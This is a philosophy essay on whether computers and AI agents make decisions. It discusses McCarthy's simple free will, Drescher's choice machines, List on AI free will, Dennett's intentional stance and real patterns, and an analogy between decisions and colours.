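In his better answer, Dietrich supposes that two goals can interfere with the comparison. Whenever duty comes out ahead, the goal of watching football lowers the importance of duty and restarts the comparison. Whenever fun comes out ahead, the goal of writing raises the importance of duty and restarts it again. If duty starts at 6 and fun at 5, and each round moves duty by 2, duty alternates between 6 and 4 and the comparison never ends on its own. Some other process has to interrupt, perhaps after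 a million rounds, pick a winner by something like a coin toss, and stop the losing goal from taking over again. Dietrich thinks a person could plausibly describe all this as agonizing over a decision and exercising the will.

Settling and commitment are two of the main features that philosophers of action look for in a decision. A process has both if it ends someone's uncertainty about what to do and then protects the result from reconsideration. Dietrich has sketched how a computer might decide, although he describes it as a way of doing without decisions.

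### Machines that compare what would happen

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, starts from the same kind of machine in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005) and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He divides the process that produces an action into two stages. The system first works out which actions are possible and what would follow from each. It then selects the action whose consequences it prefers, and does it.

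He writes $\text{Result}(a, s)$ for the situation that would come about if someone did action $a$ in situation $s$. A list of such results says what each action would lead to, but not which action will occur, so taken alone it leaves all of them open. A second formula then closes the question. For an agent $p$ with two possible actions, it is:

$$\text{Choose}(p, a_1, a_2, s) = \begin{cases} a_1 & \text{if } p \text{ prefers } \text{Result}(a_1, s) \text{ to } \text{Result}(a_2, s) \\ a_2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

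McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who prefers more money to less. One action would leave him with \$2 million and the other with \$1 million, so it follows that he does the first. The theory as a whole is deterministic, but one part of it is not, and John needs that part to choose. The results he compares need not be complete descriptions of possible worlds, and McCarthy expects them to be rough approximations.

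The formula for John's choice is a branching instruction, which Dietrich said would leave nothing to decide. But McCarthy requires the condition to compare the predicted results of different actions, while Dietrich allows any condition. Most programs contain thousands of branching instructions but none that make this comparison. Chess programs do make it, so McCarthy says they have a simple kind of free will. He offers "imitation free will" as an alternative name for readers whose philosophy rules out real free will.

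In an interview with the magazine Reason, Dennett credits the AI researcher Gary Drescher with a similar distinction, between situation-action machines and choice machines. A situation-action machine follows rules of the form "in situation X, do A". In a passage that ArtsJournal reprints, Dennett compares it to a person who keeps a list in their wallet, looks at it when something important comes up, and does what it says without knowing why. A choice machine predicts the outcomes of different actions and selects among them by how much it values each outcome.

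Drescher's 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* describes a simulated world in which the program fixes everything that will happen. An agent in this world has some fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It works out that it would get the fruit by going right and fall by going left, so it goes right. Drescher argues that the agent makes a choice even though the outcome was already certain, because choosing is a particular kind of computation and the agent carries it out. He compares this to a computer adding up a list of numbers, which really is addition even though the total was certain in advance.

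The analogy between choosing and adding is good but limited, because many people think that choosing requires more than one possible outcome, and nobody thinks that of adding. Drescher has shown that the process takes place in a deterministic world, so the remaining dispute is whether its options are genuine.

McCarthy's condition also excludes most animals, since he believes that almost none compare the consequences of their actions. A frog that flicks out its tongue at a fly does not weigh catching the fly against leaving it. He is sceptical even about dogs, though he mentions a computer scientist who claims that his own dog makes such comparisons. He also points out that practice can replace comparison with an immediate response. An experienced fire-fighter who sees at once what to do would therefore fail his test at that moment. This is awkward if the test is meant to define deciding,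 since Holton's fire-fighters choose without ranking their options. It is less awkward if comparing outcomes is only one way of deciding, and the way that most clearly involves options.

### A move that the program never makes

Suppose that a program can make move A or move B, and that it looks ahead as far as the opponent's reply. After A, the opponent can leave it with a score of 4 or 9. After B, the scores are 1 or 12. By minimax, the procedure that Samuel's program used, the moves are worth:

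$$A = \min(4, 9) = 4 \qquad\qquad B = \min(1, 12) = 1$$

It makes move A. If someone restarts it in the same position a thousand times, it will make move A a thousand times.

Option B was still open in the sense that the rules allowed it. David McAllester, an AI professor whose remarks appeared on the blog Computational Complexity (2005), thought a chess computer has options in the same way as an undecided person. Another blog, Boylston Chess Club (2005), quotes his explanation that "the computer could move pawn to king four" is true if it means the move is a legal option for the computer. But legality depends only on the game, so B would be just as legal for a machine that never represented it.

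More importantly, the program's selection depends on its score for B. If the opponent's best reply to B had left a score of 6 instead of 1, the same program would have chosen B. No change in the scores would have led it to make an illegal move, because illegal moves never get onto its list. The score for B also helps explain why the program chose A, since 4 is more than 1. If the opponent plays as expected, three of the four positions the program scored will never arise, and one of them, the position worth 1, is the reason it doesn't choose B. Drescher makes the same observation about the cliff, where the agent's reasoning about what would happen if it went left ensures that it doesn't go left.

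A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room is at 18 and off when it is at 21. Its output therefore also depends on its state, and Dietrich's formula fits it. But no part of the thermostat represents what the room would be like with the heating off, so it would turn the heating on even if the sun were about to warm the room. A controller that predicted the temperature with and without heating, and selected whichever came closer to 20, would count as having options. It might not be much more complicated than the thermostat. McCarthy rejects Dennett's view that free will requires complexity, and suggests that greedy John may be about as simple as a system with free will can get.

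A lookup table whose entry for this position is "A" would give the same move as the game program, and B would still be legal. But the table doesn't contain the score of 1, so its move doesn't depend on how B would turn out. If someone changed the scoring so that B became the better move, the program would switch to B, while the table would keep giving A until someone rewrote the entry. The table therefore lacks McCarthy's simple free will. He says the same of a program that plays tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses) from a table, and of Ken Thompson's chess programs for endings with five or fewer pieces, which also used tables. Whether a system has simple free will depends on its structure and not just on its behaviour.

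A table of scores, like the one in Samuel's program, differs from a table of moves because the program still has to compare the scores. The program therefore passes the test, since a different score for B could have changed its move.

This criterion is internal, but behaviour can be evidence that it is met. McCarthy proposed an experiment in which an ape moves a lever to push a prize off one side of a shelf or the other. The prize bounces off six baffles and ends up with either the ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, which makes 64 combinations. If the ape trained on 32 of them and then succeeded on the other 32 without further trial and error, we could reasonably conclude that it was predicting the prize's path. Memorising the training cases would not explain its success, though the ape might have found a shorter rule that covered all 64.

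### Whether represented options are real

A person or machine can represent an option without having it. Someone who doesn't know the door is locked can weigh leaving the room against staying, even though they can't leave. If a deterministic machine's options are all like this, the program only seems to have a choice between A and B.

In an earlier paper, McCarthy (2000) offered a definition of "can" that separates the two cases. He pictures the world as a set of connected machines that send each other signals. A machine can bring about a result if replacing its outgoing signals with some sequence of signals would produce that result, regardless of what the machine will actually send. The person in the locked room cannot leave, because no sequence of their movements would get them out. The program can make move B, because the game would reach the position after B if the program sent the signal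 for that move.

McCarthy illustrates this with a system of three parts that all start at 0. At each step, part 2 adds to its number an amount that depends on the signals from parts 1 and 3. Part 1 begins by sending a 2, which takes part 2 from 0 to 2. Part 2's number never decreases, so it will never be 1. Part 1 could make it 1 by sending a 1 instead, but it won't. Part 3 can't, because the signal from part 1 already takes part 2 past 1. So although the system is fully deterministic, "can but won't" is true of part 1 and false of part 3, regardless of what the parts represent.

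By this definition, the thermostat can leave the heating off in a cold room, and the lookup table can make move B. So an option can be real even if the machine makes no use of it. To make use of an option, the machine must also represent it and base its selection on how the option would turn out, as the game program does.

The definition also gives different answers depending on where one separates the person from the world. If the separation is at the joints, a person can jump over a building, because some motion of the joints would carry them over. If it is at the nerves leading to the muscles, they can't, but they can ride a unicycle even if they have never learned. McCarthy thinks that no single place is best, and that people use several notions of "can", sometimes within one sentence. Continuing to narrow them would lead to a notion on which people can do only what they actually do,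 and he considers that notion superfluous.

A critic may insist that what matters is what the system could do given its actual state and program, and that only A was possible given those. Changing the program's outgoing signal changes the system, so the definition describes what a slightly different system would bring about. This objection draws on an old argument that nobody in a deterministic world has any choice about what they do, because the distant past and the laws of nature together settle everything anyone does, and nobody has any choice about those.

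Drescher would reject the first step of that argument, and he accepts that people then have a choice about some facts of the distant past. He defines a property that the universe has at a given moment if the laws of physics imply that his right hand will be up a billion years later. If he wants the universe of a billion years ago to have had this property, he need only raise his hand now. This does not change the past or cause anything in it, but he claims to have exactly as much choice about that past fact as about raising his hand. Most people will find this hard to believe, and Drescher admits that he has no full theory of what "would be the case if" means here. One can avoid the consequence by saying that people have a choice only about what their actions cause, but a critic will then ask why the distant past should matter less to the action than the action does to the past.

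The critic's argument has another problem. Suppose an engineer adds a random element to the game program, so that in the position above it makes move B one time in a hundred. Both moves are now possible given the program's exact state and instructions, but the program is no better at deciding. It just occasionally makes a bad move for no reason. Having more than one possible outcome is therefore not enough to give a system the kind of options that deciding involves. It might still be necessary, but anyone who claims so has to explain what it contributes.

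Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defends alternative possibilities on other grounds. He sets three conditions for free will:

- Intentional agency: the system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action that it could take.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

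List notes that almost 60 per cent of philosophers in a recent survey considered free will compatible with determinism. Some of them give up the second condition, but List keeps it. An economist who explains a purchase assumes that the buyer had several things to choose from, compared them and took one. List argues that if this kind of explanation is the best one for some AI system, there is good reason to think that the system has alternatives.

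List makes this consistent with determinism by distinguishing levels of description. Someone's beliefs and desires might be compatible with two detailed brain states, one that leads to ordering wine and another that leads to ordering water. Only one order is possible given the person's detailed brain state, but both are possible given only their beliefs and desires. List holds that choice belongs to the psychological level, so the relevant possibilities are the ones the person's psychological state allows. A critic will object that this ignores the information that determines the choice, and that the result isn't really freedom.

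List's examples suggest a better defence. He never orders alcohol in a restaurant, and his friends can predict this, but he thinks he still faces a choice each time. He also thinks Martin Luther, who supposedly told his accusers that he could do no other, could have recanted, though only by abandoning his values. But those values are part of Luther's psychological state, which does not seem to leave recanting open. List's account of Luther is closer to McCarthy's "can but won't", which applies just as well to a deterministic program.

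List nevertheless denies free will to a chess computer. He argues that it can be explained equally well as a system that moves from one board position to the next by a fixed rule, without mentioning options or goals. He concedes in a footnote that the choice remains if the rule can't be stated without the computer's goals. For the full game, it probably can't. McCarthy thought that a table of moves becomes infeasible with more than five pieces on the board, so in practice the rule has to be something like "the move with the best backed-up score". This weakens List's reason for excluding the chess computer, although free will in his sense may well require more than deciding does.

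### What follows from Dietrich's definition

Dietrich defines deciding as the capacity for willfully selecting among alternatives, and he takes the will to act after the options have their scores. None of the accounts discussed earlier requires a will of this kind. Even Holton, who separates the choice from the judgement, allows that something else about the person may determine the choice. The interfering goals Dietrich describes could be one such thing.

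Requiring a separate act of will is awkward in any case. The course notes *act of choice* describe a dilemma. If deciding to do something is the same as judging it best, there is no real place for choice, but if the two are distinct, choice becomes a liability, presumably because a person who has found the best option can then fail to take it. The two are distinct for Dietrich's ordinary decider, so the will adds only a chance of not acting on the ranking.

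Dietrich's treatment of multiplication also counts against his view. He compares a machine that multiplies 4 by 7 by adding up four sevens with one that looks up the answer in a stored table. He says that only the first is a multiplier, because only the first carries out a procedure for multiplying. That machine runs automatically, and its instructions and input settle the outcome in advance, but he still says that it multiplies. He could have said in the same way that the game program decides and the table of moves does not. He almost does at one point, when he writes that automatic control flow and branching functions "capture everything there is to the notion of deciding".

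Dietrich anticipates this reply. He says a scientifically respectable version of the will could take its place beside mass and energy, but he suspects that people would not consider it the real thing. That prediction may or may not be right. Chemists went on talking about atoms after physicists had split them, even though the word means "indivisible", because most of what they had said about atoms was still true. Much of what people say about decisions would also still be true. Dietrich himself wants to keep the distinction between deciding to write a paper and breathing while he writes it, and he explains it by the different procedures the two involve.

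So computationalism implies that nobody decides only if deciding requires the kind of will Dietrich describes. His argument is more effective against people who accept that thinking is computation but hold that only humans decide, on the grounds that only humans have a will. If the will has no function in a computer, and a person is a computer, then it has no function in a person either.

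## Predicting a system by treating it as rational

Someone who plays chess against a computer usually knows nothing about its branching instructions or the scores in its memory, but predicts its moves by working out what a good player would do in its position. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) made this kind of prediction the starting point for a theory of mind. On the theory Dennett later developed, a system that people can predict well enough this way has beliefs and desires, and needs no further property, such as consciousness, to have them. Whether it also makes decisions depends on what deciding requires beyond beliefs and desires.

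### One move, predicted in three ways

Dennett described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what a chess computer will do. Suppose a player leaves a knight undefended as bait. If the program captures it, the player will win a rook with their second reply. Chess players usually count a knight as 3 points and a rook as 5, so the program would lose 2 points overall.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts the program's move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. They would have to know the state of every circuit and trace the effects of the player's last input until a reply appeared. This would work in principle even if the machine were faulty, and only this stance allows anyone to predict a fault. But nobody could keep track of so many variables. In practice, people use the physical stance for simple breakdowns, as when they predict that the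 computer won't reply because it isn't plugged in.

The design stance requires knowledge of the program but not of the physics. If the program searches four moves deep, counting both sides' moves, and adds up the value of the pieces, the predictor can do the same by hand. Capturing the knight scores 3 − 5 = −2 and a quiet move scores 0, so the program will make the quiet move. This prediction fails if the hardware does not work as designed. It can also take too much work, and Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their designers to predict this way.

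Someone predicting a chess program from the intentional stance needs to know its goals, the rules of chess and what information it has, and assumes that it will do whatever is most rational. The predictor reasons that the program wants to win and knows where the pieces are, so it will not give up a rook for a knight. This method requires some skill at chess but no knowledge of the code. It gives no definite answer when several moves are equally good, and it fails if the program has a weakness. For example, a program that looks only three moves deep will take the knight if it doesn't lose the rook until the fourth move, a mistake that anyone who had read the code could have predicted.

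After the mistake, the player can still say that the program wanted to win but didn't know about the trap. Dennett points out that when a person behaves unexpectedly, others likewise first suppose that the person hadn't seen or heard something, and only later question whether the person is rational. The revised description is useful if it leads to new predictions, such as that the program will fall for other traps of the same length. If the player explained every surprise by inventing another gap in the program's knowledge, the description would fit any series of moves, so it couldn't predict which moves the program would make.

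### Thermostats, chess programs and people

In 1971, Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He added that this definition does not imply that such systems really have beliefs and desires. In *True Believers* (1981), he made the much stronger claim that a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. This is a form of interpretivism, the view that having a mental state consists in being correctly interpretable as having it.

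The definition seems to include too much. One could correctly predict that a lectern won't move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because everyone already knew it would stay put, so attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power.

Dennett counts the thermostat as a believer, but only as a degenerate case. One might credit it with half a dozen beliefs, for example that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But the same mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little connects its states with heat in particular. Dennett then imagines giving it an eye that recognises shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the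 device could do fewer other jobs without a change to its internal organisation. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is practical, and he is then willing to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room.

A chess program falls between the thermostat and a person. The intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict its moves, and even when it doesn't identify a single move, it can narrow a long list of legal moves to about half a dozen. But the program only plays chess, and Dennett called its rationality "pinched and artificial". The intentional stance works for predicting almost everything people do, though not in every detail. Nobody can predict exactly what a stock trader will buy, but one can sometimes be confident that a particular trader won't buy utilities today.

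The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a "unity condition" that would draw a sharper line. An animal may look for food in many ways, prompted by different things it senses. There might be no physiological feature that these episodes share and the animal's other behaviour lacks, in which case describing them as looking for food adds something to the physiological account. The thermostat's behaviour is already unified, since one simple mechanism produces all of it. The chess program is harder to place because its good moves may have little in common at the level of circuits, but they all come from one routine of searching and scoring.

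In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy asked separately when it is legitimate to credit a machine with a mental quality and when it is useful, two questions that Dennett's definition combines. He held that it is legitimate when the description expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. He thought such descriptions were most straightforward for thermostats, whose structure people know, and most useful for systems whose structure they hardly know.

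McCarthy's rule is helpful for decisions because it makes the legitimacy of each word depend on what that word conveys. If a colleague has decided to take the noon flight, one can infer that she has stopped looking at other flights and will plan her morning around this one. An AI agent might have the right departure time and use it correctly, but compare flights again at every step. It would then be legitimate to say that the agent believes the flight leaves at noon, but misleading to say that it has decided to take it.

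### When a pattern is real

A critic can accept that the intentional stance works and still say that the program's beliefs, desires and decisions are a convenient fiction. Searle would compare them to the "thirst" of an unwatered lawn. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) answers by comparing beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is not a removable part of an object, but physicists use it to describe real forces. He contrasts it with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. Both points are exactly defined, but only the centre of gravity is useful in science.

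To explain what makes a pattern real, Dennett uses pictures made of 900 black and white dots. Each began as ten rows of ninety dots, in which ten black dots alternated with ten white ones to form five black bars. A program then corrupted some of the dots at random. Someone could transmit such a picture by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits, or by sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions. In his view, a pattern exists in the data if some description is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find that description.

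Suppose that stating the rule takes 50 bits. If nine dots are wrong, the sender can identify each of them with a ten-bit number, for a total of 50 + 90 = 140 bits. With 90 wrong dots, a list of this kind takes 900 bits by itself and saves nothing, but a more economical code still does. When a proportion $p$ of the dots is wrong at random, the best code for the exceptions takes on average about

$$900\,[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)]$$

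bits. Someone who uses only the rule to predict the dots will be wrong about that same proportion of them. For the noise levels in Dennett's pictures, this gives:

| Wrong dots | Rule plus exceptions | Dots predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 123 bits | 99% |
| 10% | 472 bits | 90% |
| 25% | 780 bits | 75% |
| 33% | 873 bits | 67% |
| 50% | 950 bits | 50% |

At 50 per cent noise, the description is longer than the original and the rule predicts no better than a coin toss, so the bars have disappeared. At 33 per cent, the pattern is still real despite many errors. Dennett thinks that belief and desire are imperfect patterns of this kind. He contrasts them with the patterns people claim to see in astrology, saying that nobody has become rich by betting on those, "only by selling the patterns to others".

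The same calculation works for chess moves. If a program has 32 legal moves at each turn, a record of 40 of its moves takes 40 × 5 = 200 bits. If it makes the best move three-quarters of the time, marking which turns are exceptions takes about 32 bits and recording the ten exceptional moves takes another 50, so the record shrinks to 82 bits. But the description must also include a procedure for finding the best move. If that procedure took 100,000 bits, the description would save space only after about 850 games of 40 moves. The pattern that could make a move a decision therefore belongs to a long run of behaviour, not to a single move.

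This only partly answers the charge of fiction. A falling stone's path also has a short description, though the stone makes no decisions. Someone could accept that a chess program's moves have a real pattern but deny that the pattern is one of beliefs and desires. Dennett must reply that describing the moves in terms of goals and information is what makes them predictable, and that there is nothing more to having goals and information than this. That reply is interpretivism itself, and the example of the dots is not an argument for it.

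*Really Real Patterns* (2022) criticises Dennett's account for leaving it unclear how realist he is. It proposes a stricter criterion, that a physical system realises a pattern well if a short program can compute the interpretation that finds the pattern in it. By this criterion, Searle's wall would presumably not run WordStar, because one would have to match its molecules to the program's states one by one. A chess computer would probably pass, because a short set of conventions connects its voltages with the pieces and moves.

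### Predictability as definition or as evidence

According to Dennett's theory, being an agent means being predictable from the intentional stance. List finds this too interpretivist and treats success with the stance as evidence that a system is an agent. He compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that its owner can drive but is not the ability itself. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains how things move, but gravity is not the same thing as their having a good explanation.

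Dennett's and List's views differ on chess programs that play endings from a complete table of best moves. An opponent who predicts that such a program will play the best move will always be right, so by Dennett's criterion it is a better intentional system than Samuel's program, though perhaps too narrow to count for much. On List's view, this predictive success is weak evidence of choice because there is a simpler explanation, which is that the program looks up each move.

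Dennett and List also disagree about people who are hard to interpret. Dennett says that when someone seems to hold contradictory beliefs or to deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. If List is right that predictability is only evidence, such a person might have a definite belief, or have made a definite decision, that nobody can work out from their behavior.

List's use of his own distinction raises a difficulty. He argues that one should not attribute free will to a system unless viewing it as a choice-making agent is clearly the better explanation. But if the stance only provides evidence, then the fact that it adds nothing for an ordinary chess computer does not settle whether the computer makes choices, just as someone without a driving licence may still be able to drive. To show that the computer makes no choices, List would need to say which capacity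 it lacks, and that would be a claim about how it works.

Dennett thinks how a system works matters less. He produced a second set of striped pictures by starting with blurry bands and repeatedly picking small groups of dots at random, giving every dot in a group the colour of the majority, until edges appeared. He had drawn bars only in the first set, but he thinks "bars" can be a reasonable description of both. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if matching structures exist in the brain. Dennett replies that many small processes, none of which resembles a belief, could together produce behaviour that fits the pattern of believing. If he is right, failing to find anything like a belief or an intention inside a machine would not show that the machine has none.

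### Rival interpretations of one agent

If having beliefs and desires means fitting the best interpretation, two interpretations might be equally good. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who each have a theory of what their acquaintance Ella believes and wants, and who bet on what she will do. Suppose that in a hundred bets they agree and are right 85 times, agree and are wrong 5 times, and disagree 10 times, with each of them right in 5 of those. Each is then right 90 per cent of the time. If there is also no pattern in who wins when they disagree, neither can use the other's successes to improve his own theory.

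The philosopher Donald Davidson compares such rivals to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett thinks the comparison fails because Brown and Jones expect different things. In his example, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, that does not prove that Brown had the better theory. Jones can count it as one of the errors he always expected to make, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett concludes that two conflicting patterns can both be real, with no deeper fact to decide between them.

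This is hard to accept about a decision that Ella has carried out. Jones may be entitled to keep a theory that usually works, but he can't use it to deny that she decided. Dennett partly concedes this, saying that in the last seconds, or fractions of a second, while her decision was taking effect, the evidence would shift sharply in Brown's favour. But he replies that this evidence comes from details that neither man could see from the intentional stance. A realist about decisions will say that those are the details we should examine, and that the stance was too coarse to show what happened.

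Two people might predict a chess program's moves equally well, one by assuming that it wants to protect its queen and the other by assuming that it wants to keep its pieces mobile. Looking inside the program may settle which of them is right. If it uses a scoring formula like Samuel's, they can check which property has the greater weight. But this will not always help. Dennett mentions two people who agree on everything a device will do, but who each take it to be a different computing machine and so disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He thinks there is no answer to which machine it really is.

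### Whether perfect physics leaves decisions out

Another objection is that people need the intentional stance only because they can't predict behavior from physics. Dennett credits Robert Nozick with suggesting Martians who find people as simple as engineers find thermostats. The Martians could predict the Dow Jones index's closing figure from the motions of particles, without treating anyone as a believer. If people had beliefs and made decisions only from the standpoint of less clever observers, their beliefs and decisions would not be objective.

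Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a pattern that is really there. They watch a stockbroker decide to order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict exactly how his fingers will move on the telephone dial. But he or someone else could have placed the order with countless other movements and had almost the same effect on the market. To see the pattern, the Martians would have to recognize what all these events have in common. In another example, a woman hears on the telephone that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss and will pick up some wine. A human listener can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle, while a Martian would have to calculate every turn and braking of the car to reach the same prediction.

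The Game of Life, a simple computer simulation devised by the mathematician John Conway, has no hidden causes. It consists of a grid of cells, each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole future of the grid. In principle, the cells could also be arranged to form a computer that plays chess against itself. Dennett cites an estimate of about $10^{13}$ cells for a pattern that includes a general-purpose computer. An observer who recognised the chess game could predict a coming arrangement of cells by working out White's best move, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

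The chess example is a good reply to the claim that a complete physical prediction shows there are no decisions, because the chess pattern is in the grid even though the rule for the cells does not mention chess. But the Martians could soon discover the pattern in the broker's case. They could calculate what would have happened if he had dialled with another finger, and notice that the market would have reacted in the same way. They would then know everything about the order and its effects without using the word "decide". Dennett can reply that they would have discovered decisions under another name. A critic will say that they would have discovered orders for shares, and that whether the broker decided to place one depends on what happened in him beforehand.

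### From believing and wanting to deciding

In a prediction from the intentional stance, the predictor reasons about what the agent should do. Dennett says that reasoning from a set of beliefs and desires often yields a decision about what the agent ought to do, and the predictor then expects the agent to do it. The agent need not have gone through the same steps. Dennett quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that Aristotle's account of practical reasoning would generally be absurd if it were meant to describe actual mental processes. She thought it described an order that is present whenever people act with intentions.

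Suppose a mouse sees a cat at the hole on its left and cheese at the hole on its right. Dennett predicts that it will go right, because it wants the cheese and wants to avoid the cat. The prediction is correct whether the mouse hesitates and then settles on the right-hand hole or runs straight there. Similarly, anyone who knew that Mele wanted to get into his office could have predicted that he would unlock the door, though he never decided to. We can therefore credit someone with beliefs and desires without crediting them with a decision, if a decision is an event in which they form an intention.

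One can extend the stance to cover such events. Suppose a traveller is comparing flights at nine o'clock and would switch to a slightly cheaper one if she found it. By ten past nine she has settled on the noon flight. She now ignores small savings and starts looking for a taxi. A predictor who considered only her beliefs and her desire to save money would wrongly expect her to switch. One who also assumed that, from ten past nine, she intended to take the noon flight would be right more often. By the standard of *Real Patterns*, her decision would then be real, as the point at which one pattern of behaviour gave way to another. The timing of the decision would be only as precise as the time at which the two sets of predictions began to differ.

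The same test would work on an AI agent that books flights. If a small saving could change its choice before it named a flight but not afterwards, that would be behavioural evidence that it had settled on one. The test would not show whether it had compared the flights, because an agent that had picked blindly could keep to its choice just as firmly. Samuel's checkers program would fail the test because it restarts its calculation every turn, and crediting it with an intention would not improve predictions of its moves.

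### Language models and unfamiliar situations

Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, uses the intentional stance to ask whether language models are agents. He gives two conditions for agency, which he regards as essentially equivalent. The first is that it is useful to describe the system in terms of beliefs and goals. The second is that the system adapts its behaviour robustly, across a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. However, a system can meet the first condition without meeting the second. It is very useful to say that a chess program wants to win, but the program can pursue that goal only at chess. Language models, by contrast, can respond to almost any task, but Ward notes that irrelevant features of a prompt may change what they do.

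Suppose a model books the cheapest flight when the user lists the flights by price, and the most expensive one when the user lists them by airline. The description "it wants to save money" would then predict its behaviour only when the flights were listed by price. Ward found the evidence on the models of early 2025 "surprisingly inconclusive". Training models with rewards and connecting them to tools had apparently made them pursue goals more consistently, but many researchers doubted that they had mental states at all.

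List discusses doubts like Rehak's about language models, and the complaint that they may contradict themselves from one user to the next. He cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who think that training to predict text might still produce beliefs and that the question is largely empirical. Other researchers have expressed the intentional stance mathematically to measure how well it fits a system's behaviour.

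All these applications share a problem: a description can fit every situation so far and fail in the next. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised this problem in a comment on a LessWrong forum post by jbkjr. The post, *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), denied that there is any observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. Some arguments that AI could cause human extinction assume that a system will pursue a goal in circumstances nobody has observed. Shah objected that the intentional stance's success so far gives no reason to expect this. He thought one would need other evidence, such as details of the system's mechanism or of the kinds of solution its training favours.

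jbkjr replied that one can require an interpretation to predict correctly in unfamiliar situations too. To find one that does, people would want it to match the real causes of the system's behaviour as closely as possible, which means making further assumptions about how the system works. The stance would still explain what people mean by calling something an agent, and Shah agreed.

The reply saves Dennett's definition but makes it harder to apply from the outside. People have good reason to trust their interpretations of other people, because they have similar brains and have observed one another for years in many circumstances. They have no such background with a new language model. Someone who sees only its answers may be unable to tell a stable goal from a pattern that will break at the next unusual prompt, even if the two differ only in what the model would go on to do.

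## Whether decisions depend on minds as colours do

Dennett holds that whether a system believes or wants something depends on how an interpreter could make sense of it, but he thinks the patterns an interpreter finds are real. Many philosophers have thought that colours are also real but dependent on minds. Whether a tomato is red seems to depend on how it looks to people, but "the tomato is red" is still true, and someone who calls it blue is wrong. If decisions are like colours, it could be literally true that the checkers program decided on its move, even though its truth would depend on minds.

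### Replacing the observer with an interpreter

On a dispositional account of colour, a thing is red if and only if it would look red to normal perceivers in standard conditions. A disposition is a tendency that a thing has even when nothing triggers it, so a tomato in a closed refrigerator is red because it would look red if someone took it out. Since John Locke, philosophers have called such properties secondary qualities, in contrast to primary qualities such as shape, which a thing has regardless of how it looks to anyone.

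The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains how the philosopher Crispin Wright defines "normal" and "standard". The light must be like that found outdoors, out of the shade, at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The observer must have ordinary eyesight, pay attention, know which object is in question and have the concept of the colour.

The parallel account of decisions is that a system decides to do something if and only if a competent, well-informed interpreter would judge that it does. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, finds a similar idea about beliefs and desires in Dennett and Davidson. He describes it as the bold conjecture that we can know, without making any observations, that there is no gap between the truth about what someone believes and wants and our best judgements of it. To illustrate this, he imagines an Ideal Interpreter, an idealised human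 being who can discover exactly what a person believes and desires. For decisions, the interpreter would also have to say when the system settled on something.

On this analogy, an interpreter's competence corresponds to normal eyesight, and information about the system corresponds to daylight. A competent interpreter has the concept of deciding and can work out what a system with certain goals and information has reason to do. Eighteenth-century audiences credited the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing automaton, with moves chosen by a human player hidden in its cabinet. They understood chess well enough but lacked information, because they could not see the player.

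It is harder to say how much the interpreter should know. Locke observed that blood looks red to the naked eye but mostly transparent under a good microscope. People still call blood red because they treat the naked eye as the standard. No such convention settles whether the interpreter of a checkers program should watch its moves, read its code or trace its voltages. Someone who sees only the moves can't distinguish the program from a complete lookup table, and someone who traces the voltages may stop thinking about decisions. In the comments on *Decisions are not about changing the world*, a 2018 essay on the forum LessWrong, its writer says that an agent seems less like an agent the more one knows about it. Another commenter disagrees, saying he still treats a chess program as pursuing a goal when he understands its method, as long as he can't compute its moves himself.

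Colour is a controversial model too. Byrne and Hilbert (2003), in *Color realism and color science*, report that the most popular opinion among colour scientists may be that physical objects, tomatoes included, have no colour. In *Are Colors Secondary Qualities?*, they argue that the dispositional account owes much of its appeal to a mistaken picture of perception. If they are right, colour is a bad example of a secondary quality, but decisions might still fit the description.

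### Making the fact and tracking the fact

Even a realist about decisions could accept the parallel as stated, because a good enough interpreter might always be right just by noticing decisions that already exist. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an action is pious if and only if the gods love it. Euthyphro thinks the gods' love makes the action pious, while Socrates thinks the gods love it because it is already pious. Wright wants a test to distinguish these two cases.

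He first corrects the formula. Suppose a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in the dark. If someone turns on the light to look at it, it turns green. It is red now, although it would not look red in standard conditions. Wright avoids this by putting the conditions, $C$, in front:

$$C \rightarrow (x \text{ is red} \leftrightarrow S \text{ judges that } x \text{ is red})$$

For decisions, with $I$ as the interpreter, the formula becomes:

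$$C \rightarrow (x \text{ has decided to do } A \leftrightarrow I \text{ judges that } x \text{ has decided to do } A)$$
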